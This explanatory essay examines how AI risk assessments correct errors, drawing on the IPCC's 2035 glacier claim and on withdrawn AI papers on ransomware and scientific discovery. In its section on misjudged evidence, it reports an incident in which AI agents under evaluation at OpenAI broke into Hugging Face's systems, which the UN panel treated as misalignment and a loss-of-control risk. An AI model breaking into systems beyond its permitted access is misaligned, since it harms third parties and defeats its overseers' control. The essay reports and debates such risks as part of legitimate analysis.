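# Correcting errors in AI risk assessments: errata, interim updates and public response

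## What AI risk assessments are and the ways they can be wrong

International AI risk assessments are reports in which experts review existing research on artificial intelligence and tell governments what it shows about the dangers. Two groups now write them. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Both do roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has done for climate change since 1988.

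Long reports that cover a whole field will contain some mistakes. The best-known is the IPCC's 2007 statement that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. There is no settled view of how an assessment body should respond when someone points out such a mistake. It could follow written rules for corrections, address the mistake in its next publication, admit the error at once, or check the complaint before taking a position. The choice depends partly on who controls the report's wording and partly on the type of mistake.

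### What an assessment body does

An assessment body reviews existing research and runs no experiments of its own. The IPCC (2024) describes its work as assessing published literature, and the UN General Assembly, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), similarly asked its AI panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

In its own safety report, unlike in a risk assessment, a laboratory tests a model that it built and publishes as much of the results as it chooses. It knows the model better than any outsider does, but it also wants to sell it. An evaluator's test result comes from an outside group such as METR, a nonprofit that gives software tasks to AI agents (systems that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision) and measures how long a task they can finish. A laboratory or an evaluator that suspects a mistake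 can usually run the test again, while someone writing a risk assessment can only go back to the published account.

They still depend on such accounts. The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites METR's measurements and a technical report by the AI company Anthropic on its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, alongside journal articles, news stories and preprints (papers that no journal has yet reviewed). The experts add a judgement about how far to believe each source and what the sources amount to together. IPCC authors express that judgement in a fixed vocabulary. In the 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, which made the 2035 claim a very strong one.

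### The IPCC and the two AI bodies

The IPCC's members are governments, but the scientists who write its reports are volunteers. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and the ways to limit it. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), outside experts review a first draft, and governments and experts review a second. Governments then discuss the short version, the Summary for Policymakers, line by line before approving it, but they "accept" the full chapters without a line-by-line discussion. According to *Politics of approval*, a study of the struggle over the Summary's text, sentences from the Summary turn up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and the reports of UN agencies and campaign groups. A mistake there is therefore likely to reach more people than a mistake in a chapter, and correcting it means changing text that governments negotiated.

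The International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the UK government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report and will provide a secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Short Key Updates, such as Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), are published between editions. The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration when it announced the report's guiding principles in February 2024, in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*.

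Unlike at the IPCC, the Chair has the last word on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version", under the rules that the UK government published in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations, comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The government wrote these rules for the first report only and meant to revise them for later ones, but the arrangement seems to have lasted. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the advisory panel gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition and that the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. More than 30 people wrote that edition, which makes no policy recommendations. Anthropic,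 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products it assesses, were among the reviewers of the draft, and the writers took up the comments they thought appropriate.

The UN's panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Resolution 79/325, which created the panel, allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, bars UN employees, and requires all members to disclose their conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel must give the UN one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and can add thematic briefs.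 Its remit covers the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, but excludes military uses. The Preliminary Report appeared on 1 July 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced it as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027.

No UN office reviews or approves the panel's findings. The members have to agree among themselves, and the standard they have set is fairly loose. The Preliminary Report represents their "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it.

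Neither the 2024 rules for the Safety Report nor the UN resolution provides for mistakes found after publication. The Chair of the Safety Report could presumably change a sentence without anyone else's approval. The UN panel would need some form of agreement among its 40 members, though it is less clear what form. The two bodies are also connected, so a mistake in one's work could easily pass into the other's. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN's Preliminary Report cites the Safety Report as a source.

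### Five ways a statement can be wrong

The simplest kind of error is a slip of fact or citation, such as a wrong date, a misplaced decimal point, or a footnote that leads to the wrong paper. The UN's Preliminary Report has a harmless example, listing the same *Science* article on sycophantic AI (chatbots that flatter their users) as both reference 130 and reference 131. A slip in a casualty estimate could mislead readers, but it would be the same kind of mistake, one that any careful reader can confirm by checking the source.

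A source failure is an error that an assessment inherits. The writers report a study correctly, but the study later turns out to be wrong, or its author turns out to have invented the data. Suppose a report cites an experiment in which chatbots helped novices to plan a biological attack, and the journal later retracts the experiment. The report still describes the experiment accurately but can no longer rely on it as evidence. Assessments of AI are quite exposed to this. The think tank BISI, in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), says the second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references. If one in 500 of those references failed, about three would be bad. The 2024 rules also accept some sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review.

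An assessment that misjudges the weight of evidence can get every fact right and still reach the wrong conclusion, because it relies too much on some of the evidence and too little on the rest. Critics have already accused the UN panel of this. Its first thematic brief, published in September 2026 as an "advance unedited version", concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the break-in mainly as misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued goals their developers did not intend. They see it mainly as a failure of corporate oversight.

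The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had considered the second explanation. In its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", then described the way developers train agents as the more serious concern. Both sides accept that the agents got in, but they disagree about which cause to emphasize. Probably no document could settle that disagreement, so for now the error is only alleged.

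An outdated finding was right when it was written, but the situation has since changed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at "at least 700 million". By July, the UN panel put the number using conversational AI weekly at over a billion. The two counts may not cover quite the same products, and the older sentence is still literally true because it says "at least". But a minister who quoted it in the autumn would have given listeners a figure about 300 million too low.

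Other findings go out of date faster. The February edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. In July the UN panel cited an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, half an hour would become about 1 hour 40 minutes to 4 hours within a year, which is roughly the interval between two editions. The UN panel seems to expect this. It wrote in its Preliminary Report that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision".

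The remaining kind of error is a failed forecast. If a report gave a 90% probability that AI progress would level off by 2028, and progress then sped up, the forecast would have failed, but it would be harder to tell whether the forecasters had made a mistake. Of twenty events to which a perfect forecaster gives a 90% probability, about two will not happen, so a single miss is weak evidence of a mistake. It takes a long run of forecasts to show whether the events a forecaster rates at 90% happen about 90% of the time. Some forecasts can't be tested even this way because they rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues wrote that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, which covers almost every outcome.

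These kinds can overlap in one sentence. The 2035 claim has the form of a forecast, but nobody needed to wait until 2035 to reject it because it had no sound support when the IPCC published it.

### Why the kind of error may matter for the remedy

If the error is a slip, somebody can look up the correct text and write an erratum, a published notice that states the error and gives the right version, in a few lines. The publisher still has to decide how widely to announce it. Most readers would want a press release about a wrong number in a summary that ministers quote, but not about a duplicate footnote.

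A source failure takes more work to correct, because a conclusion can be true even if its source is bad. The authors have to check whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion. If five other studies support the same sentence, they only need to change the footnote. If the sentence relied on that one study, they have to remove it, and perhaps also any claims elsewhere in the report that depend on it. Governments may go on using the passage while the authors do this work.

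When critics allege that an assessment misjudged the weight of evidence, there may be no correct text to substitute. The authors may reconsider in good faith and reach the same view. The outcome then depends on who has the authority to overrule them, which differs considerably among the three bodies. The Safety Report's Chair can decide alone, the UN panel relies on broad consensus, and governments approved the IPCC's Summary.

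Outdated findings and failed forecasts are hard to correct without losing the record of what a report originally said. A government that acted on a February figure acted reasonably if the figure was right in February, and anyone who later overwrites the figure destroys the evidence of that. If authors quietly replace a forecast after the event, nobody can check how good their forecasts are. But people find old reports through search engines and quote them without looking at the date, so a passage left unchanged can go on misleading them.

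A critic may think an assessment got a fact wrong, while its authors see an honest disagreement over how to read the evidence, or a finding that was sound when they published it. Someone has to decide which it is before choosing a remedy, and the decision often falls to the body whose work is being criticized. The IPCC now has a protocol for possible errors that defines what counts as one, but it had no protocol when it received the complaints about the 2035 claim.

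## How the IPCC handled the 2035 glacier claim

Journalists printed the 2035 claim in 1999 and a campaign group repeated it in 2005, before the IPCC published it in April 2007. At least one glaciologist says he warned IPCC colleagues before publication, but the IPCC did not publicly admit a problem until 20 January 2010.

### From a magazine article to an IPCC report

The 2035 date seems to have first appeared in print on 30 April 1999, in the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth*. *Drilling Down* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) reprints the passage, by the journalist Mridula Chettri. Chettri wrote that the International Commission for Snow and Ice had predicted that Himalayan glaciers would very probably be gone by 2035. She also wrote that V. M. Kotlyakov, a former president of the commission, had predicted that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the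 same year.

A better-known version followed in *New Scientist* on 5 June 1999. The journalist Fred Pearce had interviewed Syed Iqbal Hasnain, a glaciologist in Delhi who led the commission's working group on the Himalayas. EU Referendum's *outbreak of reticence* (2010) reprints lines in which Pearce wrote that Hasnain's research pointed to the loss of all glaciers in the central and eastern Himalayas by 2035. Hasnain's unpublished report gives no such date. Inter Press Service reported that Hasnain later denied giving Pearce the date, whereas Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate* (2011) says he could not explain where he got it. Pearce says he conducted the interview by e-mail, so the messages, if they survive, could show whether Hasnain gave him the date.

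In 2005 the campaign group WWF used the prediction in a report on glaciers in Nepal, India and China. WWF credited it to Hasnain's working group, as Skeptical Science's *The IPCC's 2035 prediction about Himalayan glaciers* shows, and also cited *New Scientist*. Two years later the IPCC's chapter on Asia cited WWF and said that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than glaciers anywhere else, and that the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. In the next sentence, the chapter predicted that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035.

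Many people have since paraphrased the first sentence as "very likely", one of the IPCC's defined terms. Banerjee and Collins point out that the chapter never used that term. The IPCC had not defined a "very high" likelihood, so the sentence only sounded like a calibrated judgement.

Graham Cogley, a glaciologist at Trent University in Canada, traced the numbers to their probable source, a paper that Kotlyakov published in 1996. He reported this with three co-authors in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a 2010 letter to *Science*. Kotlyakov had predicted that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. Someone had apparently miscopied 2350 as 2035 and applied a worldwide figure to one mountain range.

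Whoever introduced the wrong year was probably not at the IPCC. The year already appears in Chettri's article, and Banerjee and Collins found that the IPCC's paragraph matches hers almost word for word. They also found that the chapter's table of retreating glaciers shares an error with hers. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 metres in the 121 years from 1845 to 1966, or about 23 metres a year. Both tables give 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121. WWF gave the correct figure. It therefore looks as if an IPCC author copied from Chettri's article and a colleague later added WWF as the source, although Banerjee and Collins call this sequence speculation.

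Cogley's explanation fits the sentence about area very well but the sentence about disappearance less well, because Kotlyakov predicted an 80% loss rather than a total loss. The 2035 date in the sentence about disappearance may come from the same error, but accounts of Hasnain's role conflict too much to tell.

The 2035 date was far too early. Cogley and his co-authors calculated that to disappear by then, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had between 1960 and 1999.

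### Warnings before publication

The IPCC's reviewers had noticed problems in the section. Its second draft drew twelve comments from experts and four from governments, all of which the IPCC later put online. Banerjee and Collins compared the comments with the final text and found that the writing team said it had revised the passage in response to eight of them, but in five of those cases the passage had not changed. One reviewer, David Saltz, asked how 100,000 square kilometres of ice could remain after the glaciers had disappeared. The team conceded that it had failed to clarify this and kept both sentences. Japan's government questioned the probability, and the team responded by adding "likely" to the sentence about area. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures later in 2010, also criticized the handling of these comments.

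None of these reviewers seems to have told the team outright that the date was false. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist and a lead author of a different chapter, says he did. *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast* (Hood, 2010) reports his account that he alerted colleagues in late 2006, months before publication. Kaser told the *Daily Mail*, as quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), that he wrote to Murari Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter. Lal said the letter never reached him, and the newspaper did not establish whose account was correct.

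Kaser partly blamed his own profession. Glaciologists had concentrated on the IPCC's first volume, which covered the physical science, and had paid little attention to the second, which covered the effects of climate change and included the Asia chapter. Hood quotes him as saying that the experts in charge of that chapter might be good hydrologists or botanists but knew no glaciology.

The sentence was on page 493 of that second volume, in section 10.6.2, and the IPCC repeated part of the paragraph in a box in the volume's Technical Summary. The climate scientists who write the blog RealClimate noted that the sentence was not in the Summary for Policymakers or the Synthesis Report, which condenses all the volumes. So the IPCC could presumably have corrected it without reopening any text that governments had negotiated, which makes the slow correction harder to explain.

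### November 2009 to January 2010

Indian glaciologists had been murmuring about the claim since 2007, according to the science journalist Pallava Bagla in *Q&A* (Brainard, 2010). Bagla says nobody, himself included, had the courage to question a body as eminent as the IPCC. That changed in November 2009, when India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, released a discussion paper by V. K. Raina, a veteran glaciologist. Raina suggested that Himalayan glaciers might not be melting as much as people feared.

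The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science" in a television feature by Bagla, which aired in India on 9 November. He also complained that nobody had peer-reviewed Raina's work. A report reposted by Climate Emergency News (2010) quotes him as saying of Raina, "With the greatest of respect this guy retired years ago". Four days after the broadcast, Bagla published an article in *Science* on the dissent among glaciologists, and Pachauri said he was disappointed that the journal had run it.

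Bagla says he also told Pachauri directly that month that Cogley considered the date wrong by at least 300 years, and that Pachauri replied, "I don't have anything to add on glaciers" (Webster, 2010, *Climate chief was told of false glacier claims before Copenhagen*). On 5 December the BBC published Bagla's report that the 2035 date was a mistake, possibly a typographical one. The IPCC issued no correction before or during the Copenhagen climate summit that month.

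The story reached a much larger public on 17 January 2010, when London's *Sunday Times* published *UN Climate Chief Admits Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers Warning* (Leake and Hastings, 2010). The article reported that the scientists behind the warning now admitted it was based on a *New Scientist* news story, and that the IPCC would probably retract the warning. Lal was still defending the chapter around this time. He thought that if there was an error, it was in what Hasnain had asserted.

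Lal in effect blamed the source for the error. The source was partly at fault, but the IPCC's rules made the authors responsible for checking sources that had not been peer reviewed. In *'It's a mistake, but glacier melting is real'*, an interview with Jain published on 24 January, Pachauri said the IPCC had long allowed authors to use such sources as long as they verified them, and that in this case they had not. He rejected Lal's claim that the IPCC had changed its rules to allow such sources in the 2007 report.

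On 18 January Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, promised a position within two or three days. The next day Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a Belgian climatologist and IPCC vice-chairman, publicly admitted the mistake. But Pachauri told Bloomberg that same day that the IPCC would change nothing until it had examined the facts, according to CounterVortex's *UN climate panel admits error; glaciers keep melting*. The IPCC issued its formal statement on 20 January, the same day *Science* put Cogley's letter online.

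Pachauri held a press conference in New Delhi on 23 January. Nair (2010), in *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'*, reported that he called the prediction "a regrettable error", blamed a failure to follow procedures diligently, and refused to resign. He added that the prediction had at least raised awareness of the threat to the glaciers. That was an odd defence from the head of a scientific body, because it treated the alarm caused by a false date as a benefit.

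### What the statement of 20 January conceded

The statement, from the IPCC's chair, vice-chairs and working group co-chairs, is about 260 words long without its footnotes. Roughly the first half concerns a passage on glaciers and water supply from a different document, the Synthesis Report, which did not contain the error. The officers quoted this passage and called it "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science". They then turned to the Asia chapter, where the error appeared.

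IPCC (2010) conceded that one paragraph in a 938-page volume "refers to poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast Himalayan glaciers were receding and when they would disappear. The IPCC's officers acknowledged that the paragraph's authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. They regretted "the poor application of well-established IPCC procedures in this instance" and recommitted the IPCC to those procedures.

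The statement was a real admission of error by the IPCC's leaders, who did not blame Hasnain, WWF or the press. A footnote told readers where to find the paragraph, but the statement neither quoted the erroneous sentence nor mentioned the year 2035. A reader who knew nothing of the affair could not have learned from it what the IPCC had got wrong. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) noted the missing quotation and cited confirmation from Christopher Field, who by then led the working group responsible for the volume, that the statement referred to the 2035 claim.

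"Poorly substantiated" is also weaker than "wrong", because it suggests that the estimate might still turn out to be true, which was impossible. Cogley and his co-authors wrote on the same day that the claim "is wrong". News agencies reported that the IPCC had apologised, but the officers expressed regret for how the authors had applied procedures and did not directly retract the prediction.

The officers also did not address every error in the passage. Cogley listed five mistakes for the Associated Press, which published them in *UN climate report riddled with errors on glaciers* (2010). The officers' wording covers the rate of retreat and the date, and their remark about standards of evidence arguably covers the faulty attribution to WWF. They did not mention the incorrect area of 500,000 square kilometres or the arithmetic mistake about the Pindari glacier, both simple slips that a short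 erratum could have fixed.

The officers gave no corrected date either. They may not have been able to, because nobody had a good one. Kotlyakov's date of 2350 was for glaciers worldwide, so it could not simply replace 2035. The officers could still have said that the 2035 date had no scientific support and that readers should disregard the sentence. Journalists supplied their own figures instead. The Associated Press put the true date hundreds of years later, and a year afterwards Carbon Brief called the claim "a miscalculation of about 300 years". These figures seem to draw heavily on Kotlyakov's date.

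When Banerjee and Collins downloaded section 10.6.2 on 4 February, fifteen days after the statement, nothing marked the paragraph as faulty. The IPCC was plainer in its next report on the effects of climate change, published in 2014, where it called the earlier assessment that the glaciers would disappear completely by 2035 "erroneous". In Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*, Bagla took this as the first time the IPCC had accepted that the claim was false. The new report also projected that Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 if the Earth warmed by 1.8°C, and by 68% if it warmed by 3.7°C.

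### Delay and attacks on critics

The IPCC corrected the claim slowly and incompletely, and its chairman attacked the people who raised doubts. These faults should be considered separately because fixing one would not have fixed the others. For example, a faster statement could have been just as vague.

How slow the IPCC was depends on when one starts counting.

| Event | Date | Time until the statement of 20 January 2010 |
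|---|---|---|
| Kaser warns IPCC colleagues, by his account | Late 2006 | About three years |
| The IPCC publishes the claim | April 2007 | 33 months |
| Bagla's article appears in *Science* | 13 November 2009 | 68 days |
| The BBC reports that the date is a mistake | 5 December 2009 | 46 days |
| *The Sunday Times* publishes its article | 17 January 2010 | 3 days |

The fairest starting point for measuring the IPCC's delay is 5 December, when the BBC reported that the date was wrong. From then on, the IPCC's leaders could have known about the error without trusting a disputed letter or a private conversation, and they took 46 days to respond.

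Pachauri gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. On 22 January he told *The Times* that he had learned of the error from the media about ten days earlier, and that it had not been public before Copenhagen. In a taped interview about a week later, Bagla reminded him of "several e-mails, several discussions" on the subject. Pachauri did not dispute this in the exchange Webster quotes. He answered that Copenhagen had kept everyone terribly busy and that the story broke "I think in December". He said the IPCC had taken it up in early January and reached its conclusion within three or four days.

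Other evidence also suggests that Pachauri already knew of the 2035 claim, since Cogley and his co-authors mention in their letter that he had recently repeated it in good faith. But the main witness to what happened in private is Bagla, who was a party to the quarrel and won a prize for his coverage. Webster does not reproduce the e-mails.

Pachauri said the check took three or four days. It ended on 20 January, so if he was right, it began around the 16th or 17th, the weekend *The Sunday Times* published its article. About six weeks would then have passed after the BBC report before anyone at the IPCC started checking. The glaciology was easy to check, so most of the delay would have come before the check began.

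According to Webster, Raina's paper did not mention the 2035 date, so Pachauri was not defending the date when he called the paper "voodoo science". The paper did have problems. It suggested that Himalayan glaciers are still responding to the climate of as long as 15,000 years ago, an idea that Cogley and his co-authors, who had no reason to protect the IPCC, called "no-less mistaken" than the IPCC's paragraph. Ramesh also went too far when he said there was no conclusive evidence connecting global warming with the melting.

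Pachauri could have objected to Raina's paper on sound scientific grounds. Instead he objected that Raina was retired and that the paper had not been peer-reviewed, and he called the minister's support for it "extremely arrogant". The peer-review complaint backfired when it emerged that his own report had relied on a campaign group and two magazines. As chairman, he had also taken a public position on Himalayan glaciers before anyone at the IPCC had reread the paragraph containing the 2035 claim. When the error came out, the minister, Ramesh, said he felt "vindicated", although the IPCC's mistake did not show that his own view of the glaciers was right.

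Pachauri conceded little. Asked on 24 January about the phrase "voodoo science", he declined to comment and said Ramesh was a friend. In early February he told the *Guardian*, in an interview republished by Common Dreams (2010), that a personal apology would be a "populist" step, since nobody could hold him responsible for every word of a 3,000-page report. He had a point about authorship, but by then the complaint was mostly about his conduct since November, for which he was responsible. Some of the criticism came from allies. John Sauven, the director of Greenpeace UK, said the affair put Pachauri's position in question, according to *The Independent*.

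### The defenders' account

Many climate scientists, however, thought the IPCC had made one bad mistake in an enormous and otherwise reliable report, that its own community had found the mistake, and that the IPCC had admitted it within days of it becoming prominent. Mother Jones' *The IPCC's Worst Year Ever?* (2010) described "relatively minor errors" that opponents had turned into an all-out war on the IPCC's work.

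The strongest support for this view comes from the scientists who forced the correction. Jeffrey Kargel, one of Cogley's co-authors, called the paragraph horrific and the rest of the report "99.9% correct". He obviously didn't mean the number literally, but he knew the subject and had just spent weeks documenting the IPCC's mistake. In *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly*, a message to fellow glaciologists on 22 January, Kargel (2010) added that he and his co-authors were satisfied with the IPCC's response. Cogley told the Associated Press that he remained convinced the great bulk of the IPCC's work was trustworthy. If they thought the statement was good enough, that counts against the harshest readings of it. However, unlike most readers, they already knew exactly which sentence the officers meant.

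Defenders could also point out that some of the people who answered for the paragraph in 2010 had not helped produce it. Field took over the working group in 2008, after the report came out. He called the episode "an unfortunate black mark" and an area where the IPCC could do much better, which was franker than anything in the official statement. Pachauri's explanation that everyone was swamped by the Copenhagen conference is also believable, though a one-line notice would have taken little time to write.

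In a post published the day before the statement, RealClimate accepted that the claim was wrong and suggested some kind of corrigendum (an erratum). It argued that an organisation should be judged by how it deals with errors, not simply for making them, and that the IPCC should think harder about what it does between its main reports. This is a sensible test, but it moves attention from the erroneous paragraph to the IPCC's response, which was worse.

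The IPCC's defenders were largely right on the substance. Himalayan glaciers were shrinking, and the case that humans are warming the planet never depended on the Asia chapter. Pachauri (2010), in *Don't Hound the Climate Scientists*, complained that doubters were using an error about glaciers to dismiss the implications of climate change altogether, and some certainly were. These points answer people who thought the error discredited climate science, but not the narrower complaint that the IPCC took 46 days to respond to a published report and then expressed regret for the mistake without printing it.

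### What a single case can show

The affair shows that an assessment body can leave a plainly false statement in print for almost three years even when some specialists know it is wrong. The reviewers' comments went to the writing team, Kaser's letter (if it arrived) went to one author, and Bagla's questions went to the chairman. Each recipient had a stake in the text or was busy with something else, and no one was responsible for recording objections and getting them answered, which seems to be why the error lasted so long.

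We can't determine from this case how much the IPCC's handling of the error damaged it, because the organisation had too many other problems that winter. In November 2009 hackers released more than 1,000 e-mails from the University of East Anglia's climate research unit, many of them by IPCC authors. Critics read the messages as evidence that scientists had manipulated data, and the controversy became known as Climategate. When Hood reported on the glacier claim in January, he described the IPCC as already under attack over the e-mails. Nair even filed Pachauri's remarks about the glaciers under "Climategate", as if the two were one scandal. The Copenhagen summit had also disappointed many people, and British newspapers were accusing Pachauri of conflicts of interest. Polls taken afterwards reflected the combined effect of all these events.

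We also cannot know how people would have reacted if the IPCC had printed a full correction on 6 December 2009. People remember this case because it went badly, and in an ordinary year a prompt, complete erratum about glaciers would probably have attracted little notice. But that winter the e-mails were already public and the summit was about to begin, so the IPCC's opponents might have exploited an early admission just as much.

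## How wrong claims about AI risk have been corrected since 2025

Assessments of AI can repeat errors from their sources, as the IPCC did with its glacier date, and several errors have appeared in potential sources since 2025. A research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management removed a paper on ransomware, MIT disowned a student's paper on AI and scientific discovery, and METR fixed a mistake in its measurements of AI agents. A critic has also accused the UN's AI panel of errors in its Preliminary Report. These publishers differed in how quickly they responded and how much they told readers. Some people who had repeated the claims never corrected them.

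### An 80% figure for ransomware

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to release them. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. Critics later pointed to a possible conflict of interest because, according to Techzine, the company was funding the collaboration and two MIT professors sat on its board.

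The exact figure was 80.83%. The paper labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, whether or not AI had played any part in it. This gave 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in the data. If a group had once used a chatbot to polish an extortion letter, all its attacks could have been counted.

The count depends on how each group was labelled, but the footnotes show little sign of strong evidence for the labels. LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta accounted for 1,707 of the attacks, and for each of them the paper cited a general overview from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For Akira, with 314 attacks, it cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", after the period studied. Only for FunkSec, with 74 attacks (2.6% of the total), did it cite a source whose title described the group as already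 powered by AI.

The wording also became stronger as people repeated it. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to groups "utilizing AI", which could mean very little use, but the summary said that AI "drives" the attacks. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the group that produced the paper, told readers in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". On 11 September 2025, Sivesind (2025) repeated this in *When Ransomware Meets AI* and added that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Çelebi (2025) put the figure in a headline the same day.

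Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many ransomware groups, criticized the paper on social media. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes him calling its findings "almost complete nonsense" and objecting that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI "without any evidence". He also pointed out that the paper treated Emotet, malware that had not existed for many years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, wrote that he burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methodology.

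Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also reproduces Beaumont's argument that companies responding to ransomware attacks trace them to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence about how attackers get in, but it doesn't establish that AI's share was close to zero, because an attacker with a stolen password could still use AI for something else. But the authors had published a number, so Beaumont only needed to show that they had not measured it.

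MIT Sloan removed the paper in November 2025, about seven months after its date but apparently very soon after Beaumont's criticism spread. In a post quoted on Hacker News, Hutchins said the link had been working "as recently as a day ago". MIT Sloan replaced it with a note saying the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews".

The school had also promoted the paper in an article on its website. It rewrote the article, gave it a more neutral title and added an editor's note. The note on the article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, refers only to "a working paper that is being updated following recent reviews". It omits the paper's name, the figure in doubt and the reason for the doubt. The IPCC's officers did slightly better in 2010 because they gave the location of the bad paragraph.

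Siegel told reporters that the paper made three main points: criminals were using AI more, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies could prepare. The second was in effect a concession, because the paper's title had presented a measurement.

The promised revision does not seem to have appeared. The editor's note was unchanged in May 2026. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025) covers the quarter when the school removed the paper. It has four pages of awards, conferences and press interviews but does not mention the removal or the revision.

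Most of those who repeated the figure did not correct it. Sivesind's article still had no correction in July 2026, and Çelebi's headline was unchanged in June 2026. TechRadar reported the removal in an article by the same journalist who had covered the original claim for the site. He wrote that "several outlets" had cited the paper but did not mention that TechRadar was one of them. Pixel Envy found that he had not linked to his earlier story and that nobody had updated it.

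### A student's paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper on arXiv, a public preprint server. The paper was more about the benefits of AI than its dangers, but risk assessments have reason to cite such work because it bears on how far AI can speed up research and what happens to the people whose work it changes.

Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given randomly chosen teams an AI tool for designing materials, in three waves from May 2022, which let him compare scientists who had the tool with those still waiting for it. He reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. He also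 reported that the best scientists gained most and that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work. He called the paper "the first causal evidence of AI's impact on real-world R&D".

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt the research and told the university. MIT conducted a confidential review in early February 2025. About 100 days later, on 16 May, the university announced in MIT Economics' *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

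MIT gave a clear verdict but did not explain it. It said that student privacy laws and its own policy prevented it from disclosing the outcome of the review, and it mentioned "misconduct" without saying what the misconduct was. Readers therefore knew to stop using the paper but could not tell which parts of its account, if any, were true.

MIT also had trouble getting the paper removed. It understood that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper. It told Toner-Rodgers to make the request, but he did not. MIT then wrote to arXiv itself and contacted the journal to which he had submitted the paper. arXiv later took the paper down, citing incomplete ethics approval and doubts about the validity of the data.

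By then, the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had cited the paper as reference 713, among studies about AI and work. The edition came out on 29 January 2025, days before MIT's review, so its writers could hardly have known about the paper's problems, which became public on 16 May.

The UK government's page for that edition shows no correction. In October 2025 its log listed only the original publication and the addition of translations. The page describes the report as "withdrawn", but only because the report had moved to its own website, where any later notice would presumably have been posted.

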